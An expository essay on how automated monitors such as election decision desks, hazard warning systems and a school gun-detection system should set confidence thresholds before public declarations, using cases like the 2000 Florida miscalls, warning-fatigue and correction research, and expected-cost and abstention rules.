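# Thresholds for irreversible public declarations by automated monitoring systems

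## What makes a public declaration hard to take back

An automated monitor is a system that uses incoming evidence to judge whether a stated condition holds, such as that a candidate has won an election, a dangerous wave is heading for a coast, or someone on a security camera is holding a gun. Most of its conclusions stay inside the organisation that runs it, where a mistake wastes a few minutes. Mistakes in the conclusions that go out to the public do more harm, because people act on them. Election desks, emergency services and AI companies all have to decide how confident they must be before they publish a conclusion, and what to do if it was wrong.

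The standard example is the American presidential election of 7 November 2000. At 7:52 p.m. the Voter News Service (VNS), a consortium that gathered votes and exit polls for the television networks and the Associated Press, projected that Al Gore had won Florida. The networks announced a Gore win and withdrew it later that evening. In the early hours they declared that George W. Bush had won Florida, and with it the presidency, and then withdrew that too. *Election Night Coverage by the Networks* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2001) is the record of the hearing three months later at which the people responsible explained themselves to Congress.

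### Flags, referrals and declarations

Each network had a decision desk, a team of analysts who read the VNS figures as they arrived and judged when to announce a winner. The analysts saw a flag on their screens, an internal signal that an organisation can drop with little consequence. When the networks made the second Florida call, the Associated Press (AP) had the VNS figures too, along with its own separate count. Its analysts judged the race too close to call, despite what its president described to the committee as enormous pressure. AP therefore did not call the state for Bush and had no such call to retract in the morning, though it had made the earlier Gore call along with everyone else. The networks turned much the same evidence into a declaration, which is a statement telling people outside the system, who will act on it, that the condition holds. In news, a declaration that a candidate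 has won is known as a call, and a false one as a miscall.

Few monitoring systems are fully automatic. Ted Savaglio, who ran VNS, told the committee that people, not computers, made its projections. But a conclusion becomes a declaration when outsiders learn of it, whether a person or a computer reached it.

Bets can now depend on whether a call is public and how it is worded. In November 2026 traders on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on events, could buy contracts on when AP would call Alaska's Senate race. According to Hanson (2026), in *Bettors wager on when AP will call Alaska Senate race*, the rules count the moment when a call becomes publicly visible and ignore one that AP has merely "written, decided internally, or prepared for publication." They also ignore statements that a candidate is only projected to win. AP makes the same distinction. The Associated Press' *How we declare winners*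 explains that AP makes no projections and names no likely winners, and an AP text in WHYY's *AP has declared winners in elections for nearly 180 years* describes its calls as declarations, not predictions. Softer wording may protect an organisation less than it hopes. The networks spoke of projections in 2000, but the anchorman Dan Rather told viewers that they could take a called race to the bank, according to CBS News' *Election Night*, a summary of the network's own inquiry.

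A referral reports a person or event to an authority rather than the public. Few people receive it, but some of them may be armed. Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, software that searches images from more than 7,000 cameras for objects that look like firearms. On 20 October 2025 it raised an alert at Kenwood High School at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 safety staff had reviewed the image and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23. These times come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The Baltimore Banner reported that the principal had not known the alert was cancelled. Police handcuffed and searched a student, who told reporters that the picture an officer showed him looked like a bag of chips.

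The school superintendent told WMAR, a local television station, that the program had done what it was supposed to do, which was to signal an alert for people to check. That is a fair description of the flag, since the check took about two minutes and reached the right answer. The trouble arose because the district also sent alerts and cancellations, for awareness, to administrators who had no part in the decision, and the principal made a referral based on a flag that had already been cancelled. How easily an organisation can withdraw a flag depends on everyone who receives it, so a long distribution list makes a flag more like a declaration.

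### What a threshold trades away

The threshold is the level of confidence or evidence at which the monitor makes the declaration. A lower threshold leads to more false declarations, while a higher one leads to longer delays and more misses, which are true conditions that the monitor never declares. Delay is the time between the condition becoming true, or knowable, and its declaration. In an election, the voters have settled the result when the polls close, but nobody can know it until enough votes are counted, so it makes sense to measure an election desk's delay from the later point. Election desks rarely miss a result entirely, since official certification arrives within weeks. A flood warning issued after the water arrives is effectively a miss.

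Whether a declaration is false depends on what it states. Bush eventually carried Florida by 537 votes, after five weeks of recounts and lawsuits. The early-morning call in his favor was still wrong, because a call means that the race is over, and it was not. CBS News counted it as one of two inaccurate Florida calls. Networks can also retract, or publicly withdraw, a true declaration. That same night, CBS withdrew its calls in New Mexico and Washington State as premature, and both later proved correct.

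An invented example shows how the threshold affects these errors. A monitor watches 10,000 cases for twelve hours each, and the condition is true from the start in 100 of them, so the base rate, or the share of cases in which the condition is true, is 1%. The monitor starts each case at a probability of 1% and updates it as noisy evidence comes in. On average, the evidence shifts the natural logarithm of the odds by one unit an hour, upwards in the true cases and downwards in the others, with a variance of two per hour. The monitor declares the condition true as soon as the probability reaches the threshold.

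| Threshold | True cases declared | False declarations | Misses | Median delay in true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 97 | 3 | 3.8 hours |
| 90% | 91 | 10 | 9 | 5.9 hours |
| 99% | 79 | 1 | 21 | 8.3 hours |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% avoids 87 false declarations but adds six misses and about two hours of delay. Raising it from 90% to 99% avoids only nine more false declarations and adds another twelve misses and over two hours of delay. Whether the second increase is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false declaration does compared with a miss or a delay, which the error counts don't measure.

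The example makes the monitor look too reliable, because it starts with the right base rate. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) lists three factors that determine how often a diagnostic test errs in each direction: the accuracy of the test, the threshold and the base rate. Suppose that only 10 of the 10,000 cases are true, but the monitor still uses a base rate of 100 in 10,000. With the same software and the same kind of evidence, it still makes about ten false declarations at the 90% threshold, but now only nine true ones. Its declarations used to be right nine times in ten, and they are now wrong slightly more often than they are right.

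Lie detectors can tell lies from truth at well above chance in the investigation of a known crime. But the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) reports that the research council advised the federal government not to rely on them to screen employees for spies. Spies are rare, so even a fairly accurate test flags many employees, few of whom are real threats.

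AP is at the cautious end of the range, calling a race only when the trailing candidates have no path to victory. In mid-November 2026, nearly two weeks after the vote, AP had still not called the Alaska race, although it estimated that 97% of the votes were in and a Kalshi contract paying a dollar on a Democratic win cost 99.9 cents. A market price is only a rough guide to probability, but traders plainly regarded the outcome as settled well before AP was willing to declare it. Other races were also slow to be called, and PBS News' *More than a dozen key races remain too early to call* (2026) describes the position a week after election day. Waiting carries a risk too, because some candidates may present a slow call as a sign of fraud. CBS News' *Why some 2026 races won't be decided on election night* (2026), published on the morning of the vote, tried to prevent this.

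### Degrees of irreversibility

A broadcaster can withdraw a statement but cannot undo what people did while they believed it, and some of those acts are easier to reverse than others. Gore telephoned Bush on election night to concede, learned how close Florida was, and took the concession back. The reversal was awkward and may also have harmed him. John Dingell, the committee's leading Democrat, said that broadcasters' calls for Bush had fed a perception of Bush as the winner and Gore as a spoiler. Another member wrote that many people had gone to bed believing Bush was president-elect, and that the belief outlasted the retraction.

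Dingell was speaking for the losing side and offered the claim about lasting belief as an opinion, without a poll to support it. The outside panel that CNN commissioned to review its coverage had less of a stake, and it also concluded that the two calls had distorted the real state of the race and damaged the news organisations' credibility. A withdrawn call can therefore plausibly leave a lasting false impression, though nobody at the hearing could say how large that effect was.

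Trades are harder to reverse than a concession. On 7 April 2025 a false report spread that the White House would pause most of its new tariffs for 90 days. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) describes an 8% swing in share prices within about 30 minutes, and traces the report to one person's apparent misreading of an official's remark. The claim went from social media to an on-screen caption at the business channel CNBC, and then to the Reuters news agency, which credited CNBC. CNBC corrected itself on air within about 20 minutes and Reuters withdrew its story, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Even these quick corrections came too late for anyone who had bought or sold in between.

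Withdrawing a declaration cannot undo some of the actions it prompted. The school district in Baltimore County promised counselling to the affected students, which may help but does not undo the search. A family that drives inland after a tsunami warning has already faced the risks of driving by the time the warning is cancelled. A voter who goes home because television has named a winner cannot vote the next morning, although the CNN panel found no convincing evidence that early calls change turnout.

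How reversible a declaration is in practice depends largely on how soon somebody acts on it and how soon a withdrawal can reach that person. Automatic rules shorten the time before somebody acts. Kalshi's contract on the Alaska call was projected to pay out 30 minutes after AP's announcement. Its contracts on who wins a Senate seat can also pay out early, once at least four of eight named news organisations have declared a winner and none contradicts them. Requiring four declarations protects against one careless newsroom, but it would probably have failed in Florida, where the networks and AP all received data from VNS and all called the state for Gore.

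### The systems that face this problem, and the order of the work

Axios' *How media decision desks declare history* (2024) outlines how election decision desks combine live vote counts with exit polls to judge when a race is over. Hazard alert systems use instrument readings to warn the public of events such as earthquakes and floods, sometimes only seconds ahead. AI companies, including OpenAI, run monitors on users' conversations and must decide when to refer a worrying one to the police. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with tools such as email, may be able to send a report to outsiders without going through a person. Other bodies collect and publish reports of AI failures. One of them, the AI Incident Database, reproduces ABC7's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025) and files the Kenwood case as an "alleged" false positive, which leaves room for correction.

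For all of these systems, setting a threshold starts with estimating the harm each kind of error would do, because a good average record is a poor guide to that harm. Savaglio told the committee that VNS and its predecessor had been right in 99.8% of nearly 900 contests, but conceded in the same statement that this seemed less relevant after Florida. Once the harms are estimated, the threshold follows from them. The monitor then needs a probability to compare with the threshold, which means estimating one from incomplete evidence and testing whether the estimate is reliable. A system that checks the evidence every few minutes also has many chances to cross the threshold by luck, so the rule for declaring has to allow for repeated checks. The next step is to study past errors, since they show which assumptions fail under pressure. The last is to design the announcement, including the means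 of withdrawing it.

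## Pricing the errors and deriving the threshold

The threshold depends on F, the harm done by a false declaration, and S, the harm done by staying silent when the condition is true. Some of the harm in F is immediate, such as a needless evacuation or the search of an innocent student. Some appears later, because people who have lived through a false warning may ignore the next one, and some people may go on believing a claim after its author has withdrawn it. Researchers have studied the first effect mainly with tornado warnings and the second mainly in psychology experiments.

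### Whether false warnings make people ignore later ones

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, ran a regression on tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, other things being equal. A rise of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. That is a large effect, but the data don't show how people responded to warnings, and areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that the regression missed.

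Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, measured behaviour more directly by asking people what they had just done. Between 2008 and 2010 they completed 804 telephone interviews with households within weeks of 17 weather events. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. In the fitted model, a ratio ten percentage points higher corresponded to about 18% lower odds of acting.

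There are good reasons not to rely heavily on that figure, and Trainor and colleagues themselves urge significant caution. Only 11% of the sample responded, and because the false-alarm ratio is measured by county, the data from 804 people contain at most 17 different values of it. The respondents also seemed unaware of how often warnings failed. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the true ratio was above half in most of the areas. If false alarms did change their behavior, it was probably not because they had noticed and counted them.

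A larger, later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in an online survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. The actual false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they said they had acted on a warning. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, with the odds rising by just under 1% for each percentage point in their estimate. On average, people guessed that 39% of warnings were false, but the true figure for their counties was 87% or 88%. When a warning came to nothing, they mostly reported feeling relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning itself.

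This null result is based on few tornado warnings per county. The average respondent's county had received about 13 in five years, and roughly 30% of respondents lived where every warning had been false. A false-alarm ratio calculated from so few warnings is noisy, and that noise tends to hide a real effect.

Two other studies suggest an effect. In a regional survey reported in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), people who thought their warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less inclined to act on a hypothetical warning. In a driving experiment, *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received a false alert moved aside more slowly at the next alert than drivers who had received only true ones. Two false alerts slowed drivers no more than one did.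 If that pattern held elsewhere, most of the harm would come from the first false declaration.

Together, the studies support including some allowance for fatigue in F, but they don't establish how large that allowance should be, and zero is a defensible lower bound. The studies concern warnings that the same people hear several times a year, so they provide little evidence about a monitor that issues a warning once in a decade.

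### How much a retraction repairs

The "continued influence effect" is the tendency of a false claim to shape people's reasoning even after a correction. In the usual experiment, participants read a report about a warehouse fire. For two groups, the report blames carelessly stored flammable liquids, and one of these groups later reads that there were no such liquids. A third group never sees the claim. Everyone then answers questions such as what could have caused the explosions. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, the correction typically makes people rely on the claim less, but often still more than those who never saw it.

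Misinformation keeps a small influence on average after a correction. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining influence of r = −.05, a weak correlation that is only just statistically significant. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original error, and worse when that source was credible, when people had heard the claim several times, or when the correction came late. An official alert that broadcasters repeat for an hour before its withdrawal meets all three unfavourable conditions, though the issuer can at least make the correction itself.

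Experiments may also overstate how well corrections work. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, pooled 65 attempts to correct misinformation and found an average effect of r = .35. The effect was .48 for claims that researchers had made up and .14 for claims already circulating. For political claims it was .15.

A 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin found that corrections to scientific misinformation had an overall effect of 0.19 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some readers concluded that corrections fail. Butler and colleagues objected that the figure combined how far a correction lowers false belief with how much false belief remains. *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracin, 2025) puts the reduction alone at 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence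 interval from 0.28 to 0.50. It also reports signs that researchers leave unsuccessful corrections unpublished, so the true figure may be lower. Chan and Albarracin defend the combined measure as a test of whether a correction completely undoes the misinformation. The remaining false belief is the quantity that matters for setting a threshold, and it belongs in F however much the correction helped.

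Accusations against individuals may be easier to retract than false accounts of events. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which people formed an impression of a fictitious man named John from 27 statements, including one damning one, such as that he'd had an affair with his best friend's wife. After a retraction, participants in two of the experiments disregarded the accusation completely, but in the third it still counted against him. This is mildly encouraging for people a monitor wrongly accuses, though the participants had no stake in John and saw the retraction within minutes. In earlier experiments that Mickelberg and colleagues review, however, a retracted psychiatric diagnosis still affected judgments of a patient, and a retracted allegation against a politician still influenced people who supported the other party, so accusations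 that fit what people already suspect are probably the hardest to withdraw.

A prompt retraction therefore removes much of the false belief, so F can be lower for an organisation that can issue one. F still includes the harm from what people did before the retraction.

### The rule for a single decision

Suppose the monitor has to decide once and for all, and the probability that the condition is true is p. If it declares, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it stays silent, the expected cost is pS. Declaring is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

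(1 − p)F ≤ pS, which rearranges to p ≥ F/(F + S).

This is the standard rule for yes-or-no decisions with unequal costs. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) state it in almost the same form in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. If F is 100 and S is 20, the threshold is 100/120, or 83%, and it is the same if F is 5 million and S is 1 million.

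The rule also works backwards. Anyone who picks a threshold t is behaving as if F/S = t/(1 − t).

| Threshold | Implied cost of a false declaration, as a multiple of the cost of silence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1/9 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.5% | 199 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

The 99.5% standard that the NBC and ABC election desks use thus implies a ratio of 199 to 1. Small increases near the top of the scale raise the ratio sharply. Going from 99% to 99.5%, for example, doubles it.

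People deciding whether to take cover are at the other end. Ugarov (2023), in *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, asked Americans in tornado-prone states what they would do at various probabilities of a tornado within ten miles. In the internet sample, 59% would take some protective action at a probability of 10%. By the formula, they treat a tornado that catches them unprepared as at least nine times as bad as a needless precaution. An ordinary tornado warning corresponds to a probability of about 35% for an area of that size, so most of the sample would want some notice well before a warning goes out.

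The formula can also include warning fatigue. Suppose a false declaration does direct harm G and also reduces the benefit of later true declarations by a total of fS, where f is a fraction. Then F = G + fS, and the threshold can't fall below f/(1 + f), however large S becomes. If f were 5%, the floor would be just under 5%. A monitor that guards against catastrophe would still have reason not to declare when the probability is below that floor, even if false declarations did no direct harm.

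The formula needs p to be a real probability, but many monitors produce only a score. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) prices both errors for a machine-learning model that forecasts eruptions from volcanic tremors. In one scenario for Whakaari, the New Zealand volcano whose 2019 eruption killed 22 people, a false alarm costs $0.5 million. One in five missed eruptions causes a $20 million loss, so a miss costs $4 million on average. The formula would put the threshold at 0.5/4.5, or 11%. Yet the researchers ran the scenario with a cut-off of 0.6 on the model's score, which runs from 0 to 1, and the best cut-offs in their wider analysis were around 0.85 to 0.90.

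The gap arises largely because the model's output is only a proxy for likelihood, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that an eruption follows six times in ten. The practical way to choose a cut-off for such a score is to try every one on past data and add up what each would have cost. Ardid and colleagues estimate that a cut-off of 0.6 would have reduced costs at Whakaari by 36% compared with never acting. The estimate rests on five eruptions and assumes that everyone would have left the island in time after every alarm.

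### Adding the choice to abstain

Many monitors can also abstain and pass the case to a person. The engineer C. K. Chow set out when abstaining is worthwhile in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper about pattern-recognition systems in general. Let R be the loss from abstaining, whatever the truth is. The monitor then compares three expected losses: (1 − p)F for declaring, pS for dismissing the case, and R for abstaining.

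Declaring beats abstaining when (1 − p)F ≤ R, which means p ≥ 1 − R/F. Dismissing beats abstaining when pS ≤ R, which means p ≤ R/S. Between those two limits the monitor should abstain. With F at 100, S at 20 and R at 1, it declares at 99% or above, dismisses at 5% or below, and abstains in between. As R rises, the limits move towards each other and meet when R = FS/(F + S), which is 16.7 in this example. Above that value, abstaining is never the best choice and the single threshold of 83% applies again.

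In Chow's version, every error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of R, so the system names the likeliest category only if its probability is at least 1 − R. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk, its error rate on those cases. Lowering R reduces coverage and, if the probabilities are at all reliable, also reduces selective risk.

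At Kenwood High School, R was the burden of a brief staff review, which was small compared with the harm of sending armed police to a boy with a bag of chips. Chow's rule strongly favours a review here. But R must also include reviewers' mistakes and the harm done while a case waits, and both can grow when a monitor sends reviewers more cases than they can read carefully.

### The value of waiting

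Waiting is a form of abstention in which new evidence takes the place of a reviewer. Suppose F is still 100 and permanent silence about a true condition carries a loss of 20, but declaring an hour late carries a loss of only 1. At p = 0.97, the monitor is above the 83% threshold for a single decision, so under that rule it should declare, with an expected loss of 0.03 × 100 = 3.

Now suppose the next hour will show for certain whether the condition is true. If the monitor waits, it will never make a false declaration, and it incurs a loss of 1 for the delay only if the condition is true. The expected loss is 0.97, less than a third of the expected loss from declaring now. Declaring at once is the better choice only when 100(1 − p) ≤ p, which puts the threshold at 100/101, or about 99%. The threshold has risen because the alternative to declaring is now a short delay instead of permanent silence,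 while the probability and harm of a false declaration are unchanged.

Evidence is rarely so conclusive. Suppose the next hour's evidence points the right way 90% of the time, whether the condition is true or false, and that the monitor must then declare or stay silent for good. Favourable evidence raises p to 99.7%, and the monitor declares. Unfavourable evidence lowers it to 78%, and the monitor gives up. The expected cost of this plan has three parts:

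- 0.87 for declaring true conditions an hour late
- 0.30 for false declarations that slip through
- 1.94 for true conditions that the monitor drops

The total is 3.11, slightly more than the loss of 3 from declaring now, so the monitor should declare now. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy of the next hour's evidence | Expected cost of waiting at p = 0.97 | Threshold for declaring now |
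|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.97 | 99.0% |
| 95% | 2.04 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3.11 | 96.9% |
| 80% | 3.97 | 94.3% |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 3.97 | 83.3% |

The last two rows show the same cost because, at p = 0.97, declaring remains the lower-cost choice even after unfavourable evidence of 80% accuracy. The monitor would declare whatever the evidence showed, so waiting for it would add the cost of delay without any benefit.

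These sums also force a final decision after one hour, which is often unrealistic. Let the first hour's evidence be 90% accurate as before, but let a second hour settle the matter. The monitor can then declare after favourable evidence and wait again after unfavourable evidence. The expected cost drops to 1.37, and waiting is once more the better plan by a wide margin. Much of the value of a delay can come from being able to extend it. (Looking again and again also gives a false condition more chances to cross the threshold by luck, which the estimate of p has to allow for.)

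The idea comes from environmental economics. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, both published in 1974, considered irreversible projects, such as building over a wilderness. If better information is on its way, even a risk-neutral planner should be more reluctant to go ahead than the expected benefits alone would suggest. The value the planner preserves by waiting is now called option value.

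Silence can also be irreversible, which weakens or reverses the argument for waiting. In the first version of the example, where an hour's wait resolves all the uncertainty, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the loss from the delay exceeds about 3.1. An election desk loses little by waiting until morning, but someone standing on a volcano may not have an hour, and for that person the loss from delay is close to the full loss from a miss.

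Waiting also changes the meaning of the implied ratios. A desk can hardly go without ever naming the winner of an election, because officials eventually certify the result. If the next batch of votes would settle the race, a 99.5% threshold implies only that a false call is 199 times as bad as waiting for that batch, which is far easier to defend than saying it is 199 times as bad as never naming the winner.

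### When the condition is rare

Both the formula and the calculations about waiting start from p, which people tend to overestimate for rare conditions. If a condition is true in 1 case in 10,000, and a monitor flags 99% of the true cases and 0.1% of the others, then in a million cases it flags 99 of the 100 true ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 others. Of these roughly 1,099 flags, 99 are right, or 9%.

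The same calculation is easier to extend in odds. Before the flag, the odds that the condition is true are 1 to 9,999. The flag is 990 times as likely to appear when the condition is true as when it is false (99% divided by 0.1%). Multiplying the starting odds by this likelihood ratio gives odds of about 1 to 10, the same 9% probability as before.

A probability of 99.5% means odds of 199 to 1. Starting from odds of 1 to 9,999, the evidence needs a combined likelihood ratio of 199 × 9,999, or about 2 million. The flag supplies a factor of 990, so the remaining evidence must supply a factor of about 2,010. Even a flag from a second, equally accurate monitor with independent errors would raise the probability only to just under 99%. For a single flag to reach 99.5%, a monitor that caught 99% of true cases would need a false-flag rate of about one in 2 million.

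The hard part of confirming a detection is finding independent evidence. A second program that examines the same photograph may well mistake the same bag of chips for a gun, so its agreement adds almost nothing. Evidence of a different kind, such as a witness or another camera angle, is more useful.

A flag that is right 9% of the time can still be useful. Under the rule for a single decision, it justifies any response for which a miss is at least about ten times as bad as a false alarm. Having someone look at the image for a minute easily meets that condition, but publicly naming a suspect almost certainly doesn't.

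### When the costs are unknown or fall on different people

All of this takes F and S as given. A critic can fairly object that nobody knows how much harm a wrongly called election causes, or how much a search at gunpoint harms a teenager. Some components have official prices, but these differ between countries. Ardid and colleagues cite a value of $2.7 million for a life in New Zealand and $12.5 million in the United States.

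Any threshold implies a ratio between the harms of the two errors, even if nobody states it, and so do other choices that look neutral. Schneider and colleagues show that ranking yes-or-no models by accuracy amounts to assuming that both errors are equally harmful. Working out the implied ratio at least lets people debate the assumption.

American tornado forecasters, for example, began paying more attention to false alarms after the deadly storms of 2011, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. By 2015 the false-alarm ratio had fallen from 73% to 70%, and the share of tornadoes that forecasters detected had fallen from 75% to 58%. If each detected tornado corresponds to one correct warning, then for every 100 tornadoes there were about 67 fewer false alarms and 17 more misses. Making that trade deliberately makes sense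 only if a missed tornado is at most about four times as bad as a false alarm. Most of Ugarov's internet respondents put the figure at nine or more. The comparison is rough, and an emergency manager told The Christian Science Monitor that not all of the missed storms were cause for concern. The calculation also doesn't show whether four is the right figure, but forecasters and the public can discuss that figure, which is hard to do with a target for the false-alarm ratio.

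It also helps to check how precise the estimates need to be. In the example with F at 100 and S at 20, if F could be anywhere from 50 to 200, the threshold for a single decision lies between 71% and 91%, so a monitor at 97% should declare across the whole range. The choice between declaring now and waiting an hour for conclusive evidence is more sensitive to the estimates. With the same range for F and a delay cost between 0.5 and 2, the threshold runs from 96% to 99.8%. Because 97% falls inside that range, the arithmetic can't settle the choice, and someone has to make a judgment.

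Even large errors in estimates such as F may do limited damage where evidence arrives quickly. Doubling F doubles the odds the monitor needs before making a declaration. In the earlier example of 10,000 monitored cases, evidence in true cases raised the natural logarithm of the odds by an average of one per hour. Doubling the odds requires a rise of 0.69, so overestimating F by a factor of two would delay a typical true declaration by about 40 minutes. Where evidence arrives over weeks, the same error would delay it by days.

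Sensitivity analysis does not address the objection that the two kinds of error harm different people. At Whakaari, false alarms would mostly have hurt tour operators and would-be visitors, while a missed eruption kills people on the island. People harmed only by false declarations would prefer a threshold of 100%, and people harmed only by missed events would prefer zero. Adding their losses together gives a threshold in between, which neither group has agreed to. Ardid and colleagues suggest calculating the gains and losses for each group separately, which shows who bears the losses but not how much they ought to bear.

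For some hazards, a system can partly avoid choosing one threshold for everyone by publishing the probability and letting people apply their own. Ugarov estimates that giving American households probabilities instead of plain tornado warnings would save between $76 million and $139 million a year in casualties and lost time. The higher figure allows for differences in how people value their time, because those who lose more by stopping work can wait until the probability is higher. The estimate depends on what people said they would do. This approach doesn't work for accusations, because the accused person can't choose how probable an accusation must be before others believe it.

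The last alternative does not use S. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 how to fix a maximum false-positive rate and catch as many true cases as possible within that limit. The best rule is to declare whenever the likelihood ratio of the evidence passes a cut-off, set so that the false-positive rate just meets the limit. An organisation can announce the limit in advance and check itself against it. A person at risk of a false accusation may find a firm limit more reassuring than a promise that somebody has weighed the harms.

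However, the limit applies to cases in which the condition is false, while the public sees only the declarations. The monitor in the rare-condition example meets a limit of 0.1%, yet 91% of its flags are wrong. If the condition were true in 1 case in 100, 91% of the same monitor's flags would be right under the same limit. An organisation that wants most of its declarations to be true has to cap the share that are false, which again requires the base rate. A stricter cap means more misses, so choosing the cap still implies a value for S, even if nobody writes it down.

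## How election desks estimate a result from a partial count

An election desk has to estimate the probability that a candidate has won while votes are still coming in, and the first votes to arrive are rarely typical of the rest. *How the Decision Desk Works* (Trussler, 2023), a teaching text written for NBC's decision desk, illustrates the procedure with an invented state that has 15 counties and two candidates. The votes arrive in 18 updates, where a real desk might get hundreds. Trussler generated the data, so it is known in advance that the Democrat wins with 58.2% of the vote.

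### From the raw count to an estimate

The first update contains 7,773 votes from five counties, and the Democrat has 27.8% of them. Nearly half the votes come from one county where the Democrat gets about 5%. Using the raw share as a forecast would underestimate the Democrat's final share by 30 points, and the raw share doesn't reach that final level until about the twelfth or thirteenth update.

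A better method is to estimate each county separately. The model projects that a county's remaining votes will split the same way as those it has already reported, and uses the statewide 27.8% for counties that have reported none. It then weights each county by its expected number of votes, since a plain average would count a small county as much as a large one. Turnout isn't known yet, so Trussler guesses that every county will cast 95% as many votes as last time. This version gets close to the final result after about the eighth update, which is still late in the night.

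Past results improve the estimate most. Heavily Democratic counties tend to stay that way, and when a state moves towards one party, its counties often move by similar amounts. In Pennsylvania, Josh Shapiro's share of the 2022 vote for governor was about seven points higher than Joe Biden's share of the 2020 presidential vote, and the gap was fairly even across the state. The model compares each reporting county with its own previous result, averages the changes, and applies that average to the counties that have not yet reported.

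In the five counties that have reported, the Democrat's share is up by an average of 2.4 points. A county that has not reported and was 74.0% Democratic last time should get an estimate of 76.4%. Trussler's code gives it 71.5%, because it calculates the change as the old share minus the new one and then adds the negative result. This sign error makes the estimate for every unreported county about five points too low at the first update. The statewide estimate is still roughly right from the start, though a little low. Trussler attributes the low estimate to unrepresentative early votes and uneven shifts, but the sign error probably explains part of it. The average also depends heavily on one county, which moved by 11.6 points, while the other four moved by less than 0.6 points each.

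The last correction replaces the guess about turnout with totals from counties that have finished counting, because a partial count gives only a rough indication of a county's final total. By the twelfth update, four counties have finished, and on average they cast 79% as many votes as last time, far below the guess of 95%. Once at least three counties have finished, the model uses their actual totals and applies their average ratio to all the others.

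### Counties that behave differently

Those four turnout figures also show how a statewide average can skew an estimate. The two finished counties that lean Republican cast 70% and 68% as many votes as before, while the two that lean Democratic cast 88% and 91%. If the rest of the state followed the same pattern, applying a ratio of 79% everywhere would overestimate the vote in Republican areas and underestimate it in Democratic ones.

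NBC's desk divides a state into strata, which are groups of counties with similar politics or a shared location, such as the Philadelphia suburbs. It estimates the shift and the turnout separately in each stratum because they can differ between strata. In 2020, suburban counties shifted a lot and rural counties did not. The drawback is that each estimate rests on fewer counties, which matters most early in the night.

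Strata don't help if a county's first votes differ from its later ones. The precincts in the far northeast of Philadelphia are the city's most Republican, so if they report first, the city seems to have moved to the right. Analysts can check county websites to see which precincts have reported, but Trussler concedes that sometimes they have to wait. The desk is very sceptical of any county that appears to have moved far from its last result.

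The voting method causes a similar problem. Especially since 2020, Democrats have been more likely to vote by mail and Republicans in person, and many counties count one kind of ballot before the other. Election desks can correct for this by treating each combination of county and voting method as a separate county. They then use mail votes from Maricopa County, Arizona, to predict only other mail votes from Maricopa, and do the same for election-day votes. But the data on voting methods are full of errors, and Trussler reports that the models built to use them worked in "maybe 3 states". Mail ballots counted early can also differ from those counted late, and Trussler blames this difference for Fox News calling Arizona too soon in 2020.

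### Measuring the uncertainty

The textbook formula for a margin of error assumes a random sample, so it doesn't apply to a partial count. Desks instead run their model on past elections as if the votes were arriving for the first time, and record how far the estimate was from the final result at each stage of the night. They use the typical size of those errors to judge how much to trust a live estimate at the same stage. Trussler demonstrates the method by simulating 500 election nights and running the model on each.

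If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a desk reaches 99.5% confidence when the leader's estimated share is 2.58 standard deviations above 50%. Trussler describes the errors as errors in the margin, but the model as printed produces the Democrat's share of the vote. The difference matters because one extra point of share adds two points to the lead in a two-candidate race. The table treats the published standard deviations as errors in the share.

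| Update (of 18) | Standard deviation, in points of vote share | Estimated share needed | Estimated lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 54.2% | 8.5 points |
| 6 | 1.11 | 52.9% | 5.7 points |
| 12 | 0.85 | 52.2% | 4.4 points |
| 16 | 0.45 | 51.2% | 2.3 points |
| 17 | 0.34 | 50.9% | 1.8 points |

If the figures are instead errors in the margin, the leads needed are half as large. Trussler does not include the simulation code, so it is safer to assume the larger leads.

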